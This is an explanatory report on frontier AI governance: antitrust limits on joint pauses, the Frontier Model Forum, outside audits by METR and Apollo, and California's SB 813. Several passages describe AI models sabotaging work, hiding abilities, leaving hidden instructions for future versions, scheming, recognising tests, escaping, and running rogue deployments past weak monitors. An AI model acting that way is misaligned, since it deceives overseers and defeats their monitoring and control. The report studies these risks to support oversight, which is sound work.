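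Few of those experts wanted Congress to create an exemption. One said that industries had long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that courts would start excusing harm to competition for any fashionable social goal. Officials from both parties have been similarly sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work does not need one. Kanter is probably right about shared warnings and joint research, but his answer helps much less with binding agreements to delay training, for which the companies most need legal certainty.

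The signatories of the White House Accord promised to meet regularly and develop standards, but the accord does not exempt them from antitrust law, because a president's encouragement does not replace an exemption from Congress. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and approved.

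A legal duty to pause would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Federal antitrust law also does not apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises, so a state could in principle approve a joint testing rule and have officials oversee each decision. California's SB 53 does not do this for joint pauses. A state that tried would need expert staff and should expect a challenge from the federal government.

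Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and rules on the overall pace. It describes the second step of his plan as democratic governments and industry working together, whereas in September he described it as companies coordinating. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to his post in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Antitrust law allows Anthropic to make that kind of delay on its own.

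### The Frontier Model Forum

Rival AI companies can already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, as Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes guidance on topics such as evaluations and safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund for outside safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

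This work falls mostly within the two safer kinds of cooperation. The forum is useful for spreading a warning or agreeing on what a good test looks like, but it cannot order a member to delay a model or fine one that ignores its guidance. Its founders did not include xAI or any Chinese developer, so even a unanimous agreement among them would have left out serious competitors.

Other self-regulatory bodies have more power. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes a range from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions, and identifies antitrust as the main legal limit on them. If the forum required members to pass a safety test, and cloud companies agreed to serve only its members, developers would take the test seriously. But a developer that failed could sue, claiming that its rivals had combined to shut it out of the market. The forum would have a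 better defence if independent experts set the test, any developer could take it, and those that failed could appeal.

### Would an agreement protect the leaders?

Critics suspect the leading companies want to slow down because they are ahead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told them to stop pretending they needed antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is more sympathetic to regulation but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too want structured safety talks until the federal government provides leadership.

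The economic argument is that rules can raise rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies it to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted voluntarily and wants governments to require of its competitors. A $10 million audit costs a company with $20 billion in sales 0.05 per cent of its sales, but it costs a company with $50 million in sales 20 per cent. Leading companies could also write tests that suit their own methods. A developer of open-weight models might be unable to meet a rule requiring it to withdraw a dangerous model, however safe its models are.

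But a slowdown and a costly entry test affect the leaders differently. If only the leading companies slow down, their rivals have time to catch up. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a six-month pause by the leaders alone could erase their lead, which a cartel would normally avoid. The leaders benefit more clearly if the rule also binds the companies behind them, or if it lets them save money by competing less while customers have no better alternative.

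The suspicion is therefore a good reason to limit what the companies may agree on, even if Amodei's fears are sincere. A rule could apply only to models above a capability threshold, which would spare most small companies, and outsiders could write the tests. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a supervised process for developing standards and a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. Supervision would make it harder for the leaders to hide a private bargain, but it would need a public body with enough authority and staff.

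## How do outside auditors examine a frontier AI company?

No American public body yet has that authority, so outsiders depend mostly on the auditors a developer lets in to find out whether its safety claims are true. METR, the nonprofit that helped analyse the summer's escapes, does much of this work. It studies how people could lose control of AI systems, and its published reviews describe in some detail how an audit works.

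### One audit, step by step

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. By sabotage it meant misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an outside check of that argument. METR takes no payment for such reviews, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free use of their models.

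Anthropic's report covered only nine routes to sabotage. For example, a model might hide a weakness in code to help a later model, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself out of the company's control. The report left out other dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic based its argument on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR had to judge whether those claims were true and whether they supported the conclusion.

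Anthropic gave METR the full report, including passages it would later remove from the public version. It also shared a draft critique by one of its own teams, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold in its safety framework. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked the company to confirm them. METR followed up on some answers in writing and in calls with staff, asking, for instance, how Anthropic had checked that its monitors were accurate and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

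METR rated each claim on the quality of the evidence, the soundness of the reasoning, and whether METR agreed with it. It graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical, where critical meant likely to change the main conclusion. METR disputed, for example, Anthropic's argument that a model would usually gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models fewer chances to do damage. METR replied that a model might still hide its abilities to mislead researchers while it waited for a better opportunity.

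The most serious disagreement was over the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Anthropic thought that a model with bad intentions would reveal them there on any complex task. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing them down, but considered this unlikely given what earlier models had done and how limited Opus 4 was. METR found no critical problem and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

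Anthropic saw METR's criticisms before publication and revised its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The exchange improved Anthropic's argument, but it also meant METR helped strengthen the case it was judging.

Before publishing its report, Anthropic removed details of how it trains its models, how it filters their training data and how successive models differ. METR compared the two versions and asked whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the cuts were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced secrecy and openness, and whether they affected any point in dispute. It found the cuts reasonable. Readers could therefore learn from a reviewer who had seen the missing passages that Anthropic was not using the cuts to hide bad news.

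METR ended with recommendations, including better tracking of incidents and further tests. Anthropic had no duty to adopt them, but METR was able to return to the subject when it reviewed parts of later Anthropic risk reports. METR lists such reviews in March, May, October and November 2026.

Nearly all the non-public evidence in the 2025 review came from Anthropic, and METR could not publish the company's answers to the checklist. METR could find flaws in the argument, but it had few ways to tell if an answer was false.

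### Four levels of assurance

One auditor may read a company's documents while another searches its computers, and both may report that they found no problem. The search is better evidence, but a reader may not know which method each auditor used. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear.

| Level | What the auditor can see and must take on trust | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
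|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties the company claims | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
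| AAL-3 | The relevant systems and processes across the company, with still fewer assumptions | The same, with greater confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to verify the company's claims even if it tries to mislead the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how much confidence a finding deserves, not how safe a company is, so an AAL-2 audit could establish quite firmly that a company is dangerous. METR's review of the sabotage report was at most AAL-1, since Brundage and colleagues describe that level as the highest reached in practice even a few months later. To reach AAL-2, METR would probably have had to examine the monitoring records itself, rather than ask Anthropic how the company had checked its monitors, as it did in 2025.

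Higher levels require access to more kinds of evidence. Brundage and colleagues list the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. Companies have reason to worry about leaks, so an auditor might let only a few members of its team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to read directly.

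Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. Existing methods can catch carelessness or motivated reasoning at a company, but they are much less likely to catch a company that falsifies its records.

Audits also go out of date because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes faster.

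### Risks before release

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that, until recently, developers usually brought in outsiders after most of the training and shortly before launch. By then, a developer's own staff may have used the model for some time. The attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so an auditor who arrived just before its launch would have come too late.

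Some problems also start during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions during training that told its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor who tests only the finished model and doesn't see this behaviour cannot tell whether the developer removed it or the model learned to conceal it.

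Even a well-chosen test of a finished model can mislead an auditor. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and the research group Apollo Research trained two models to read and reason about rules against deception before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a range of tests. But OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, so the rate could have fallen because o3 had become more honest, because it recognised the tests, or both.

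Training records can help settle such questions. In TecnoAndroid, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, gave the example of a model that scores well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone who can see the training data and test logs can establish whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

METR has tried to assess companies and their internal use of AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about the controls on them. METR did not tie the assessment to any model release and intends to repeat it periodically. It considered whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge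 or permission. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

### Anthropic lets METR in

The next step was to place outside evaluators inside a developer for longer. When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, the companies had not settled what the evaluators could see or publish. Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. One of its sources said that Anthropic later became more open (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Deciding what to publish is difficult because the details of how a company trains a model can be both a valuable secret and important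 evidence of its dangers.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a scheme with three tiers:

- **Narrow reviews.** The evaluator investigates a limited question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Broader reviews.** The evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can dispute them in public.
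- **Employee-level access.** The evaluator works inside the company with much the same access as its staff, and has publication rights similar to those for broader reviews. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture (how the models are designed). The architecture could matter to an auditor because a design change might make a model's reasoning harder to read.

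METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only for information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover. A company could still remove an important fact under such terms, but its auditor might object.

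Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners on site at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, which would leave other things unexamined. METR is also at Anthropic by invitation, whereas banks can't refuse their examiners.

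Krell's objection is strongest against a general claim that METR has approved Anthropic. Six people can do a good deal if they choose a few important questions and say what they left out. METR has promised to describe the limits of its scope and access in its report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and described them as a first phase focused on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use.

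Apollo Research has the most fully described task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
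3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone would be able to detect it.

The claims support each other. Suppose Apollo found no attempt at subversion in the records of internal use. That would be reassuring only if the fourth claim were also true, because otherwise an attempt might have left no visible trace. To check the first claim, Apollo can examine training data and the rewards a model received to see whether OpenAI's methods ever rewarded it for deceiving its supervisors.

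METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors again. Transluce, a research group, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps or possible improvements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

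Goodfire, the fourth organisation, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will monitor training runs and help fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but helping to repair a model is a different job from telling the public whether it is safe.

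All four assignments concern models behaving in ways their developer did not intend. Brundage and colleagues want auditors collectively to cover deliberate misuse, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction as well. OpenAI could pass all four reviews even if no one had checked whether a foreign government could steal its model weights.

### What staff may tell an auditor

The most contentious terms in Apollo's agreement cover conversations with staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

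Apollo also cannot publish a claim merely because an employee made it. It must either establish the claim independently or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest and explain how this limited the conclusions.

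Requiring confirmation is defensible, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour may do unfair damage. The list of approved staff is harder to defend, because an employee who fears that managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to ask them for permission to discuss it. Public Radio quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that unrestricted interviews "help you find your blind spots."

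OpenAI can redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
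| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Code, data, training results and unfinished versions of models that bear on the four claims |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because sharing it is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may talk as they would to a colleague, outside the closed categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others after Apollo has involved OpenAI |
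| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, but needs proof or an attestation for what staff tell it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR can publicly dispute them | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many researchers said that OpenAI had not delivered what Altman promised. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and that Transluce sees only the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has cleared. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism.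 OpenAI said METR's assessment will be less extensive than the one METR proposed in October. Under that proposal, METR would ideally have had access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company did not mention Altman's much stronger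 pledge.

The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI says that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and an ordinary employee does not need approval for each colleague. But the arrangement goes well beyond testing a finished model. Apollo can question unfinished versions of a model and read their reasoning during training, which may be more useful for its four claims than general access to the building.

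Fear of leaks explains some of the restrictions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. Evaluators can also be targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks justify secure laptops and supervised rooms, but they do not justify requiring a cleared assessor to get permission to speak to a particular engineer.

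### The October dismissals

Rules about staff conversations already mattered at OpenAI before the November agreements. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

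Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation. He says the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any intellectual property. Wang warned colleagues that they could be fired next if they raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

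OpenAI denies all of this. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it discovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their public letter described. The company also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

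Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. Their accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI could sincerely believe that the researchers told METR too much, and the researchers could sincerely have believed that METR needed the information. A written rule on what staff may tell an auditor would have made this dispute less likely. Anthropic now has one, which names the categories staff may not discuss and lets them talk about everything else.

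ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the researchers urged OpenAI in their letter to keep its promise to admit outside monitors and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, and the November agreement suggests that it did not. Their other fear, that colleagues would become afraid to speak, is harder to check because an employee who says less to an auditor leaves no record of what they held back.

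### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta gave METR access for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and METR has also worked with them and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. xAI was not one of the report's four participants, but METR says xAI has given it access to models for evaluations and research. Under the White House Accord, Google, Meta and xAI are each due to hire an external auditor by the end of December. Anthropic has given METR continuing access inside the company, which none of these steps provides.

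An auditor can examine some models without the developer's cooperation. METR tested DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without involvement from either Chinese company. With open weights, an auditor can run and even alter a model, but can't learn from the weights how the developer's staff use it internally or what problems arose during training.

### What published assessments have found

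Auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that invite them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

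METR found that Anthropic had not proved its case, but it did not find that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. It is useful for an auditor to be able to publish such a finding. The finding did not oblige Anthropic to withdraw the model or rewrite the report, but it gave customers and lawmakers a reason to discount the company's reassurance.

Outside reviews at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI that summer both found previously unknown weaknesses in the systems that monitor the companies' own agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, conducted the OpenAI review from 21 July to 11 August. They had deep access to code and documentation and could talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept its devices on the premises.

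OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently reveal where it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, and OpenAI was expanding the monitoring system while they tested it. Outsiders must therefore rely on OpenAI's word about the current system, although they have good evidence that the earlier one had flaws.

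The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was limited instead by the amount of material. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent a total of six days on site over three visits. They had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Korbak nevertheless credits the outside investigators with revealing the scale of the attack.

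More access alone will not solve this problem. An evaluator with an employee's laptop can open far more records than six people can read, and the companies' agents keep producing more. Auditors will need better tools for searching the records, and a way to check those tools, before they can say with confidence that something did not happen.

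## How can a government authorise private auditors to act for it?

METR and Apollo can examine frontier developers only because the developers invited them, on terms the developers helped write. A government can give auditors more authority by certifying their competence, requiring developers to hire them, or attaching legal consequences to their findings. California has chosen to certify auditors, though no one has to hire one. Illinois will require audits without certifying the auditors, and a bill in Congress would require audits and certify the auditors.

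### Regulatory markets

The fullest plan of this kind is the regulatory market, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "no help with biological weapons" into a good test. Companies have the skill, but when they write the tests they also decide how much risk the public should bear, and nobody elected them to do that. In a regulatory market, government therefore sets the goal, and private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching it.

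Their main example is testing whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces when it will begin licensing testing companies, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one.
2. It sets the required outcome. The tests must justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use the model to make listed toxins more easily.
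3. An expert group at the licensing agency judges whether each applicant's methods meet that standard, and it licenses several companies.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company and pays its fees. It can switch to another later.
5. The company tests the model. It can impose requirements on the developer and collect fines, using powers that come partly from the contract and partly from the government.
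6. The agency keeps checking the testing companies' results, and can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because they must all achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. A lax regulator might win clients for a while, but it would lose them all if the agency revoked its licence.

Licensing private regulators works only if the agency that oversees them can tell when one is too lax. For self-driving cars, the agency can count crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a careless regulator approves models that together create a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. There is a 95 per cent chance that no disaster would happen in five years, so the agency would learn almost nothing from waiting. It would have to attack some of the approved models itself, much as Hadfield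 and Clark suggest that governments try to break into drones that a private regulator has passed.

That takes expert staff, which governments were already short of. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and warn that their model cannot make up for a government unwilling to regulate. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis.

Hadfield and Clark expect the agency's job to be easier in one respect, because it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But the US has only about five leading frontier developers, so the agency would supervise roughly as many regulators as there are companies. Competition among regulators would also be limited. Hadfield and Clark doubt that several regulators could survive where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. With five developers and five regulators, each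 regulator might depend on a single client for all its income.

A regulatory market could be more useful across borders. Each government would license only the regulators it trusts, and a developer could hire one licensed in every country where the developer sells. The United States and China, for example, would not have to agree on a technical standard. The same approach could help American states, whose separate AI rules the industry often complains about.

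### Ball's safe harbour

Ball adopts Hadfield and Clark's competing, licensed regulators but makes joining voluntary and gives members a safe harbour. The private regulator writes the technical standards and audits each member once a year. A government commission oversees the regulators but has no broad power to write rules, so it judges only whether a regulator is competent. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government would also decide what the regulator must achieve. Ball would let lawmakers add targets later, such as a maximum number of incidents, once they have data.

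The safe harbour covers only harm from other people's misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal, but it could sue the developer only if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models, including harm from a model that escapes during testing. Certification would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit by Hugging Face over the July attack.

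Ball defends this by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company that carried the call, because a technology with so many uses would be impossible to sell if its supplier were liable for all of them. He also fears that, without his scheme, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI standards in whatever cases reached them.

The more developers fear lawsuits, the more the safe harbour attracts them. If certification costs $20 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in lawsuits over misuse will join, but one that expects to pay $5 million will not. The scheme would therefore be weakest in states where victims already find it hard to sue. Unless certification prevents the harm, victims bear the $100 million in losses. Ball suggests milder versions, in which the safe harbour covers only incidents below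 a limit, such as $500 million in property damage, or courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

Ball's penalty for a lax regulator is hard to use because it strips all of the regulator's clients of protection. If most of the leading developers had chosen the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose them all to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct, but then a regulator that was only somewhat careless might face no penalty. The commission could handle such cases with suspensions and conditions, which Hadfield and Clark include.

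### How SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California's SB 813 originally closely resembled Ball's proposal, and its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball held a fellowship. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the original bill would have had the state attorney general designate private certifiers, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. A developer sued for injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if a certifier had approved its model, unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct. Ball's proposal would let victims sue over gross negligence, but the bill's defence would have defeated those claims too.

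The committee's staff objected that people who are immune from lawsuits have less reason to be careful, and that their victims bear losses they did not cause. The bill also gave the state little control over the certifiers. The attorney general could not change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence. Fathom itself hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about lawsuits, both opposed the bill.

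The legislature then rewrote it several times, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who authorises the private body | Who sets the safety standards | What certification or an audit does for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | The private body | Defeats most injury and damage claims |
| Later in 2025 | Attorney general | The private body, within minimum requirements set by the state | Creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the victim can rebut |
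| January 2026 | A new state commission | The private body | Nothing specific |
| Summer 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | The commission, at a minimum and an advanced level | Counts as relevant evidence |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody; the agency sets criteria only for auditors | Counts as relevant evidence |

The summer version of SB 813 came closest to a regulatory market, because a public commission would have decided what a safe system had to achieve. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven commissioners could have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its standards.

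The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much narrower. The Government Operations Agency designates independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 it must publish what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them, and how it will suspend or remove an IVO. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. An IVO's first annual report is due at least 12 months after its designation, so if the agency waits until the deadline to publish its rules, the legislature will not see a report before 2029.

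Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The law gives IVOs no right to inspect anything, so an IVO's access will depend on its contract with the developer, as access for METR and Apollo does now. The agency must consider whether an IVO has enough technical experts and is free of control by the company it assesses. That company may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

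There is no longer a safe harbour. An audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. If a developer's model helped someone attack a hospital, the developer could tell the court that it had arranged an audit, but the hospital could still win by proving that the developer was careless. The hospital might even use the audit as evidence, if the auditor had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it.

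### The dispute over California's law

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the summer version because technical rules written into a statute soon go out of date, while a permanent commission could keep revising them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked that the state would set goals and independent experts would check whether AI systems met them. The signed law has no commission and sets no goals for AI systems, so these arguments, though good, are for a bill that California did not pass. The law can still help a company or a court tell a competent auditor from an incompetent one.

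Opponents doubt that it will do even that. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told McNerney that the state was creating official AI auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit. It complained that applicants would not have to show a minimum level of experience, hold recognised accreditation or prove that their methods work. A state title could then make a weak auditor look trustworthy. The association would rather build on international standards, and noted that one committee has already published more than 20 on AI. TechNet, another trade group, warned that companies could face conflicting ideas of best practice from California, Ohio and Connecticut.

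The agency can answer the fair complaint about weak auditors by setting demanding criteria. TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and two other industry groups also said in a letter opposing SB 813's companion bill, AB 1405, that AI auditors should be certified professionals who face legal consequences for misconduct. They called the existing field "virtually non-existent", and changing that requires someone to set the qualifications.

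The Business Software Alliance also objected to the clause on lawsuits. A company that skips an audit may worry that a victim's lawyer will ask why, so voluntary audits could become necessary in practice. The association wanted the law to state that skipping an audit could not by itself establish negligence. It also pointed out that the bill does not explain how a standard becomes an "identified" one. That uncertainty is a defect, but the pressure to get audited may be the most useful thing in the law, because it gives developers their main reason to hire an IVO.

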